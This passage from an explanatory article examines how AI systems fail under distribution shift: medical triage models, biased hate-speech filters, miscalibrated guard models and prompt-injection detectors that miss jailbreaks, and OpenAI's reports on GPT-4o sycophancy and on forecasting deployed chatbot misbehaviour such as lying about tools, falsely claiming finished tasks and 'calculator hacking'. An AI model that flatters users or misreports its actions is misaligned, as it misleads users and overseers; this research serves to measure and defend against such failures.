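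Basar and colleagues couldn't measure calibration because they had only the software's yes-or-no results, without the underlying probabilities. The label-free tool of Li and colleagues wouldn't work either, because it requires the model's internal scores. A radiologist who sees only the yes-or-no result can't tell whether the software gave a wrong answer with 51% or 99% confidence.

The way studies define the right answers also makes such products look somewhat better. Basar and colleagues counted only abnormalities that a radiologist could also see on the X-ray. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, a 2026 comparison of two other commercial installations, applied the same rule and kept 1,981 of 3,573 abnormalities confirmed by CT. The rule is fair for judging software that reads X-rays, but it excludes 1,592 abnormalities that patients did have.

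### A triage example

Suppose a hospital uses a model to read scans and sends every case below 90% confidence to a doctor. The numbers here are invented.

| Per 1,000 scans | Home hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scans sent to a doctor | 200 | 210 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 150 |
| Wrong answers sent to a doctor | 35 | 45 |
| Wrong answers nobody reviews | 15 | 105 |

Errors triple at the new hospital, but unreviewed errors rise sevenfold because the share of errors that the rule catches falls from 70% to 30%. The doctors' queue grows by only ten scans, so they can't detect this rise from their workload.

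The model's confidence scores are too high here. It gave at least 90% confidence to the 790 scans that nobody reviewed, so calibrated scores would mean at most 79 errors among them, but there were 105. At the home hospital, there were 15 errors among 800 such scans, so the same scores were, if anything, too low.

An error count also doesn't show what kinds of errors a model makes. Two models that are each wrong on 50 scans in 1,000 have the same accuracy, but one might miss 40 cancers and raise 10 false alarms while the other misses 5 cancers and raises 45 false alarms. If we judge a missed cancer to be as bad as 20 false alarms, the first model's errors are as harmful as 810 false alarms and the second's as harmful as 145.

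With that ratio, a follow-up test is worthwhile whenever the risk of cancer exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. Overconfidence can put a patient on the wrong side of this threshold. With a calibration slope of 0.634 and $a=0$, a patient whose predicted risk is 3% has an actual risk of about 10%. A doctor relying on the prediction would send the patient home, when a correct estimate would justify the test.

### Whether doctors catch the errors

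Experiments suggest that doctors who review a wrong answer often don't correct it, contrary to the assumption behind the triage table. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

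| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the doctors at the new hospital in the triage example did as well as the very experienced group, they would correct about 20 of the 45 errors they reviewed, and 130 wrong answers would get through instead of 105. They might do better, since they would know they were reviewing only cases where the model's confidence was low. The experiment is also artificial, because nobody's treatment depended on the ratings and the researchers chose the error rate.

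Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers of X-rays gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points for students. On the overall figures, the feedback raises average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about a quarter of the time, so deferring to it is often sensible. Deference becomes a problem after a distribution shift, when doctors keep trusting the system as much as they did when it was more accurate.

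Doctors may also follow misleading AI advice after classifying a case correctly themselves. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which an AI gave trainee radiologists misleading estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, the trainees still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

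These experiments vary whether the advice is right, but not how confident it looks. *Augmentation or erosion* raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes doctors more deferential, and notes that the studies it found hadn't tested this directly. A study of pathologists, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, proposes showing them the system's confidence. This could help if the system is calibrated, but at the new hospital in the example, it would put a figure of 90% or more next to each of the 105 unreviewed errors.

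### Recalibrating and retraining

A hospital with enough labelled patients of its own can estimate $a$ and $b$ in the equation above and use them to correct every prediction. In the bypass example, a prediction of 90% would become something nearer 80%. Doctors should then be able to rely on the predictions for the average patient, because the correction needs only two estimates, though a hospital may take a long time to collect enough cases of a rare disease.

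Recalibration doesn't change the order of the predictions as long as $b$ is positive, so the AUC for bypass patients would stay at 0.645. In terms of Amodei and colleagues' two aims, the model would better indicate when it is likely to be wrong, but it wouldn't make fewer errors. A single correction for the whole hospital can also leave some groups of patients with bad estimates, which was the problem in the intensive care study.

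Retraining on local patients can also improve the ranking. The most extensive evidence comes from the second Epic model, which all four health systems trained on their own patients. All four got better results than with the old version. But Epic changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis at the same time, and Wong and colleagues had no version without local training for comparison, so they couldn't say how much of the gain came from local training.

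Training on one hospital's data can also teach a model shortcuts that work only at that hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could perfectly distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays, partly because the two departments used machines from different manufacturers. The pneumonia rate also differed, at 41.1% for inpatient X-rays and 32.8% for emergency department X-rays. A model trained and tested at Mount Sinai could therefore use signs of which machine took an X-ray to help predict pneumonia, and still pass every internal test until the hospital replaced a scanner.

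A model's performance can also decline over time at the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, started with a COVID-19 X-ray model that had an AUC of 0.76. Its AUC was 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, whose data were collected over a period that ran almost a year longer.

### What patient records can't show about harm

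Most of these studies are retrospective, meaning that researchers run a model on old records and compare its answers with what happened. This can establish how many cases a model would have missed, but not whether the errors would have harmed anyone, because a doctor might have caught them or the treatment might have been the same anyway. The benefits are equally uncertain. At Michigan, the old Epic model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly. The records don't show whether an alert would have led a doctor to treat them sooner, or whether doctors would have ignored it because of the thousands of false alarms.

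Collecting data while a model is in use solves only part of this problem. Wong and colleagues did so, but their definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. If the model gave a septic patient a low score and the doctors also missed the sepsis, the study would record no sepsis and count the low score as correct. An alert may also cause the opposite error by prompting a doctor to order the tests and drugs that make a patient without sepsis count as a case. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new model came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

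To measure harm or benefit, a hospital would have to randomly assign patients or wards to care with or without the model, then compare deaths and complications. Wong and colleagues didn't design their study to measure effects on mortality. They would have liked to at least run both versions of the model without showing doctors any alerts, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

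## Offensive and harmful content that systems pass as acceptable

Amodei and colleagues also warned that a system could produce offensive content while confidently rating it as harmless. A year earlier, an image classifier had made one of the best-known offensive errors in machine learning.

In June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a programmer in Brooklyn, noticed that the new Google Photos app had put pictures of him and a friend, both Black, in an album named "Gorillas". The app had created the album automatically, according to The Telegraph's *Google Photos labels black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. About two hours later, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, a senior Google engineer asked for permission to examine his account data and find out what had gone wrong.

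### When all errors count the same

Amodei, who had worked at Google, discussed the incident in a 2016 interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Transcript* (Conn, 2016). He said that "the neural net didn't know that it was offensive". A classifier has no information about offence unless somebody puts it into the training data or the training goal. Amodei described the usual goal for an image classifier as the fraction of images it classifies correctly. That measure counts labelling a person as a gorilla and labelling a spaniel as a terrier as equally bad errors.

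Suppose a classifier makes 50,000 errors on a million test photographs, and ten of them are like the one Alciné found. Fixing all ten would raise its accuracy from 95% to 95.001%. A new version that made ten more such errors but mislabeled eleven fewer dogs would count as an improvement in accuracy.

Developers can treat some errors as worse than others, as in the earlier example of missed cancers and false alarms. Suppose a picture must show either a person or a gorilla, and labelling a person as a gorilla is 1,000 times as bad as leaving a real gorilla unlabelled. The app should then display the "gorilla" label only when its probability is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. This threshold protects people only if the classifier's probabilities are roughly right. If the classifier is 99.95% confident that a picture of a person shows a gorilla, the app will still display the label.

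### What Google did, and what caused the error

Google apologised and removed the label. A 2015 news report copied on Time.Graphics, *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’*, described the removal as temporary and said it also covered searches for gorillas. Eight years later, the app still couldn't find them, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported the same of Apple's photo app. In May 2024, Google announced a new search for Photos that uses its Gemini models. The announcement, *Ask Photos* (Selier, 2024), doesn't mention gorillas, so it is unclear whether the block still applies.

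Removing a label prevents the error however confident the classifier is, which no confidence threshold can do. But the app then fails on every real gorilla, and the fix works only for labels that somebody has thought to remove. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that in 2020 a Google image-labelling service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer "gun".

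The cause of the 2015 error is uncertain. Amodei blamed both the classifier and its training data but gave no details. Business 2 Community reports that the fixes Google named included better recognition of dark-skinned faces, which suggests that the classifier did worse on them. Many people infer that the training photographs included too few dark-skinned people. If so, there was a sub-population shift between training and deployment. But none of these accounts describes the training data or gives the classifier's confidence. The error may have been overconfident, or the app may have displayed a label despite the classifier's low confidence in it.

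### Dialect as a shortcut

Content filters are classifiers that label text as acceptable or unacceptable. They can pass harmful text or block harmless text, and relying on particular words can cause both errors.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. The researchers estimated from each tweet's vocabulary whether it was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, or in English more typical of white Americans. In both collections, the workers had more often labelled tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive. The researchers then trained a filter on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets from the same collection.

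| First collection | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Tweets wrongly flagged as offensive, out of those without that label | 46.3% | 9.0% |

The filter was more accurate on tweets in African American English but also five times as likely to flag them wrongly. This can happen when most of the tweets in that dialect are labeled offensive. For example, if 920 of 1,000 tweets are labeled offensive and the filter gets 98% of those right, it can get nearly half of the other 80 wrong and still have an accuracy above 94%. A developer who compared only accuracy would conclude that the filter worked better for speakers of the dialect.

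Some of the labels were probably wrong too. Sap and colleagues asked new workers to rate 1,351 of the tweets. Workers given no further information said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend somebody. The figure fell to 33.1% when workers were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Distribution shift is therefore only part of the problem. The training and test labels contain the same bias, so a filter that learns it scores better on an in-distribution test.

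The filters showed the same bias on a separate collection of 56 million tweets, where they flagged tweets in African American English about twice as often as white-aligned tweets. Calling this difference bias assumes that tweets in the two dialects are equally offensive on average. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a similar bias in filters trained on five sets of tweets.

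Sap and colleagues also give an example of a filter scoring harmless text as highly toxic. Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and a sentence with the same meaning in African American English 95%.

### HateCheck

A filter that relies on individual words should fail in predictable ways. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* to find such failures. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 3,728 short texts in 29 groups. Each group tests a filter on one kind of text, such as threats, misspelled hate, or hateful remarks quoted by people who condemn them. Some of the texts are harmless but written to resemble hateful ones as closely as possible.

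They tested two commercial filters, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two models they trained on public collections of tweets. For three of the four systems, the table gives the percentage of texts each classified correctly.

| Text | Correct answer | Trained on tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | hateful | 87.2 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Hate with altered spacing | hateful | 43.9 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
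| Statements that reject hate | harmless | 12.8 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | harmless | 26.6 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All hateful texts | hateful | 75.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless texts | harmless | 36.0 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

Perspective caught every direct threat but also flagged 96% of harmless, negated statements, such as a statement that no member of a group deserves to die. It seems to have responded to the hostile words without accounting for the "no". SiftNinja got most of the harmless texts right only because it flagged few texts of any kind. The model trained on tweets recognised only 35% of the test texts about women, compared with about 70% for each of the other six groups.

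Röttger and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence. Because they designed the texts to be difficult, the percentages don't estimate how often the filters fail on a real platform. They tested the commercial filters in December 2020 and January 2021, so the results are out of date for those products. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages.

### Calibration of language-model filters

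Many newer filters are language models. These *guard models* read a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply and output a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". The probability the model assigns to that word serves as the filter's confidence.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve datasets. On prompts, the average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4 points for WildGuard to 28.5 for Meta's Llama Guard. On one set of prompts, WildGuard, Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3 were clearly overconfident. They gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, but their ECEs were between 20 and 29 points.

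Liu and colleagues also tested the filters on *jailbreaks*, prompts that attackers write to get around a model's safety measures. WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on these prompts, which means that it found most of the harmful ones with few false alarms, but its ECE was 34.9 points. Most of this error must be underconfidence, though it is easy to misread as overconfidence. With that F1 score, at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. By the paper's definitions, at least 21 of the 34.9 points must therefore come from verdicts that deserved more confidence than they got.

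Llama Guard was overconfident on a set of plainly harmful requests, where its ECE was 68.1 points. A yes-or-no verdict always has a confidence of at least 50%, so underconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above 50 points. Llama Guard must have passed at least a third of these requests as safe.

Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the reply. Meta trained Llama Guard on replies from its own Llama models, and the filter's ECE was 10.5 points on replies from Llama 2 but 49.4 on replies from Solar. WildGuard's training data came from a wider range of chatbots, but its ECE still varied from 9.2 to 37.3 points.

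None of the three corrections that Liu and colleagues tried solved the problem. Temperature scaling, fitted on one small dataset and applied to the others, lowered a filter's average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts by at most 2.2 points. Another method adjusts the probabilities according to the filter's verdict on a blank input. It helped five of the six filters that classify prompts, but raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4 to 24.1 points.

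### Counting confident errors

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a filter that works differently. An ordinary guard model reads a text and predicts a single word, the verdict. Their filter, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of the words in the text and measures how well a language model can fill them in. It does this once with the label "safe" attached to the text and once with the label "unsafe". The score is

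$$s=\log p(\text{text}\mid\text{unsafe})-\log p(\text{text}\mid\text{safe}),$$

and the probability that the text is unsafe is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Any word in the text can contribute to the score, so a single alarming phrase should have less influence on the verdict.

The researchers measured an *overconfident error rate*, which is the share of all test cases that a filter gets wrong with a confidence above 90%. For example, if a filter gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and its confidence is above 90% on 60 of them, its overconfident error rate is 6%, even though most of its errors are overconfident. The paper plots these rates but doesn't list them. LLaDA-Guard is among the filters with low rates, and Qwen3Guard, one of the best at detecting harmful text, has a substantially higher rate.

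The paper lists other measures for each filter. In this table, the log penalty is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the filter gave to the correct verdict. For a wrong verdict, $-\ln q$ is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%.

| Filter | F1, % | Harmless prompts passed, % | ECE, points | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.9 | 87.9 | 8.8 | 0.33 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 77.0 | 10.9 | 0.48 |
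| NemoGuard | 83.2 | 80.3 | 12.6 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 80.2 | 13.8 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.8 | 93.2 | 12.7 | 1.69 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 35.7 | 98.0 | 16.1 | 0.51 |

NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log penalty is more than three times as large, probably because it makes many more errors with near-total confidence. By this measure, its probabilities were worse than giving every text a 50% chance of being unsafe, which would produce a log penalty of 0.69. ShieldGemma passed 98% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but its low F1 suggests that it also passed much of the harmful text.

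Lek and colleagues also tested whether filters meant to judge a reply were judging the prompt instead. They took 250 harmless replies and paired each with a harmless prompt and then a harmful one. With the harmful prompt, Qwen3Guard flagged the same replies 42 percentage points more often, WildGuard 31 points and LLaDA-Guard 6. Harmful prompts and harmful replies tend to occur together in ordinary test data, so a filter can use the prompt as a shortcut for judging the reply.

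LLaDA-Guard's better calibration is encouraging, but its own developers ran the comparison. They also had the same network predict the verdict directly, and it missed more harmful text that way. They didn't report that version's calibration, so the improvement may come from the underlying network or the training data rather than the new method. Neither this study nor the one by Liu and colleagues compares each filter's results with its results on in-distribution data, so they can't separate the effect of a shift from faults the filters already had.

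### Leaving out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did make that comparison for filters that detect malicious prompts. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company that could benefit from evidence that existing protections are weak. But the datasets are public and Fomin released the code, so others can check the results.

The study combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks and *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page. The harmless ones include office emails and general questions. Fomin ran each prompt through Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and recorded the activity in its last layer. Fomin then trained a linear classifier on these recordings to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones.

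Fomin tested the classifier in two ways. Ordinary *cross-validation* shuffles all the prompts together, divides them into five parts, and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. *Leave-one-dataset-out* trains the classifier on every dataset but one and tests it on the one left out. The AUC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out, so the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models in place of Llama, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

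Six datasets came with their own test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy when training included the dataset | Accuracy when training left it out | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
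| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small gaps mean little.

One possible explanation is that six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. The enron dataset, for example, contains only harmless office emails. If nearly every email in the training data is harmless, a classifier can get the emails right by recognising that they are emails. Shuffling doesn't expose this, because the emails in the test part are harmless too. When Fomin left the emails out of training, the classifier wrongly flagged 17% of them. A classifier that treats the look of an email as a sign of safety may also make the more dangerous error of passing a malicious instruction inside one.

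The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues could benefit in the same way from recognising the hospital. Fomin found that a classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, so the prompts contained the information needed for the shortcut.

Whether the shortcut explains the gap is less clear, and Fomin doesn't claim that it does. Datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts had a gap too, of 12.5 points on average once Fomin had excluded one that was almost entirely malicious. Fomin also looked for features whose weight in the classifier depended on a single dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$, then

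$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

is the share of the weight that remains in the worst case. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 kept less than half. But removing those 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data didn't close the gap either.

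Part of the drop may have a simpler explanation. Some datasets contain kinds of attack that are rare in the others, so leaving them out removes the only examples the classifier could have learned from. The overall AUC of 0.912 also compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers (Fomin had merged two datasets), and differences in scale between their scores could lower the AUC. The accuracy figures also fall, though, and they don't have that problem.

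### Confidence in missed attacks

The AUC measures only ranking, so it doesn't show whether a filter was confident when it missed an attack. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured this confidence for three publicly available prompt-injection detectors. For each one, Biswas set a threshold that flagged about 1% of harmless prompts on a standard test, then used the same threshold on other kinds of attack. The share of attacks that a detector missed ranged from 1% to 97%. For every kind of attack, the detectors rated the missed attacks, on average, at least 99% likely to be harmless.

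Part of this is true by definition, because an attack counts as missed only if its score is below the threshold. If the threshold is low, every miss looks confident. Another of Biswas's results doesn't depend on the threshold. On a set of 60 malicious instructions hidden in documents and 778 harmless documents, one detector had an overall calibration error of 6.2 points, which looks acceptable. On the 60 attacks alone, the error was 90.7 points, because the detector gave them an average attack probability of about 9%.

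The attacks were 7% of the set, so an error of 90.7 points on them could add at most about 6.5 points to the filter's overall calibration error. If one document in a thousand contained an attack, the same failure would add less than 0.1 points. Overall calibration error is therefore least informative about missed attacks when attacks are rare.

### Opposite failures behind one score

False alarms also matter more when attacks are rare. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless prompts would have an F1 of 95% on a test that is half attacks. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts in real use were attacks, the same filter would catch 95 of them and block 4,995 harmless prompts, so only about one in fifty blocked prompts would be an attack.

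Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, measured both kinds of error for seven prompt-injection detectors. One of the three detectors they trained themselves had an F1 above 98% on held-out data, but blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related topics from public collections. They chose these prompts for their resemblance to attacks, so the detector should block a smaller share of ordinary users' harmless prompts.

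Two of the detectors failed in opposite ways when the subject of the text changed. DistilBERT, a small language model, found only 43.5% of the attacks in text about computer code, though it found nearly all of them elsewhere. A simpler detector that counts words and word pairs still found the attacks in legal text, but it wrongly blocked 25.2% of the harmless legal texts. A single score for performance under distribution shift would show both failures as a decline. An operator would need to know which kind of error had increased, because lowering the threshold would help the first detector catch more attacks in code but would not reduce the second detector's false alarms.

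Shire and Kim also tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 95% and a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on the outside prompts. They trained one network, DeBERTa, five times with different random seeds, each time choosing the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the F1 on held-out data hardly changed. An operator who replaced one copy with another and kept the old threshold could block a very different number of prompts.

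The usual remedy for false alarms is to add harmless prompts that look like attacks to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts that Shire and Kim had written to resemble attacks. On the outside prompts, the false alarm rate stayed far above 10%, and adding more examples didn't help. The detectors may have learned to recognise the style of the added prompts. They may also have relied on style from the start, because a language model had rewritten all the harmless prompts in the original training data but only some of the attacks. Developers who wrote both the added prompts and the test prompts would have concluded that they had fixed the problem.

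## Pre-release tests of chatbots compared with real use

Like Shire and Kim, chatbot developers write or choose most of the tests their models must pass before release, so they too can miss failures that appear outside those tests. OpenAI has published accounts of two ChatGPT problems that users encountered in real use.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, a pattern known as *sycophancy*. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

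OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Staff had run *offline tests*, which use fixed sets of prompts, on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. They had also run safety tests, mostly about harm by malicious users, and an *A/B test*, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

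The A/B test is the most instructive of these because real users asked their own questions, so a difference between test and deployment inputs can hardly explain why it missed the problem. It measured whether users approved of the answers, and people often approve of flattery. A larger test would only have measured that approval more precisely. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and believes that the update's changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Training and testing therefore shared the flaw of treating users' approval as a sign of a good answer.

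OpenAI didn't publish how often either version gave sycophantic answers, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the new one was. The episode also doesn't show that the offline tests were wrong about the skills they measured, such as mathematics.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Four months later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. For example, ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer its training should have prevented. ChatGPT's content filters had also let some harmful text through, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was.

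If developers test mostly with short exchanges, this is a sub-population shift between evaluation and deployment. But OpenAI didn't say how long its test conversations were or give failure rates for short or long ones. The statement shows that the weakness existed, but not whether the tests had missed it. Length may not be the only cause, since people who write hundreds of messages about suicide probably differ from people who mention it once.

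The later evidence of improvement also comes from tests. The Decoder reported OpenAI's figure of over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% safe to 60%, or from 60% to 90%, and the first would leave four times as many failures. OpenAI designed these conversations to resemble high-risk ones, so how far the gains carry over to real users depends on how closely the tests match real conversations.

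### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a way to test a new model on what users actually write. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, call it *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. Pick random points at which a user of the current model has just sent a message, and keep each conversation up to that message.
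2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the list of misbehaviours and the grading instructions for each, then count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use. An AI grader checked the conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as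 falsely claiming to have finished a task.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a forecast on 6 March 2026, before release. They then improved the simulation and registered a new forecast on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

They compared the method with OpenAI's existing tests, which were built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They used both methods to predict whether each kind of forbidden content would become more or less common with the next model. The table shows the number of correct predictions over three releases and nine kinds of content.

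| Change in the real rate | Predictions | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| By less | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Only four of the 13 larger changes involve GPT-5.4. Three of the six changes that the difficult prompts missed concern extremist content, where the test found no failures in any version and so predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10 and the other method scores 9. Nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so a developer can't apply the first row's success rate to a particular forecast.

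In one case, the difficult prompts did give a misleading picture of real use. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on these prompts, but in real use the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. A model can get worse on the cases its predecessors handled badly while improving on ordinary ones, which are far more common.

### Forecasts that missed

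Predicting a behaviour's rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, an error of this size would give a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Some errors were much larger. The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

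| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, a chatbot uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast that this behavior would fall to about a sixth of its earlier rate, but the rate tripled. A developer who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

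Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat the simple assumption that every rate stays as it was with the previous model. They scored each forecast $p$ by

$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\bigr],$$

where $K$ is the number of misbehaving replies among $N$ real ones. A lower score is better, and a forecast that is far too low for a common behaviour costs a lot. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse, so the prediction failed. It was closer to the truth for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and for three of the nine whose rates had changed less.

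This average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Leaving out fabricated facts alone would have made it favour the simulation, while leaving out lying about tools would have shifted it much further towards assuming no change. With 20 behaviours and one release, the test is too small to show whether the simulation does better than assuming no change.

For six of nine kinds of content, the simulation scored better than rates estimated from the difficult prompts. But the researchers corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the real rates, so they don't treat this result as confirmed.

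### Changed inputs or a poor simulation

A replay can be inaccurate because users of the new model write different things from users of the old one, which is a shift in inputs between evaluation and deployment. The simulated environment can also differ from the real product. To separate these two causes of error, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations that its own users later had with it.

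Suppose a behaviour occurs in 30 of 100,000 real replies. The replay on the new model's own conversations finds 3, and the replay on the old model's conversations finds 2. The first replay uses the same inputs as real use, so the tenfold gap between 3 and 30 must come from the simulation. The two replays differ only in their conversations, so the remaining factor of 1.5, between 2 and 3, comes from the change in inputs.

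The largest errors in the real data came mostly from imperfect simulation of the product's environment. With a perfect copy, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves users. Simulating tools is the harder long-term problem, because a reply may depend on a web search or a file whose contents have changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

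Their solution is to have a second AI model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Another model judged which sessions were real and which were simulated, and at first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. The figure rose to 49.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Rates of misbehaviour in the simulated sessions were also close to those in the real ones.

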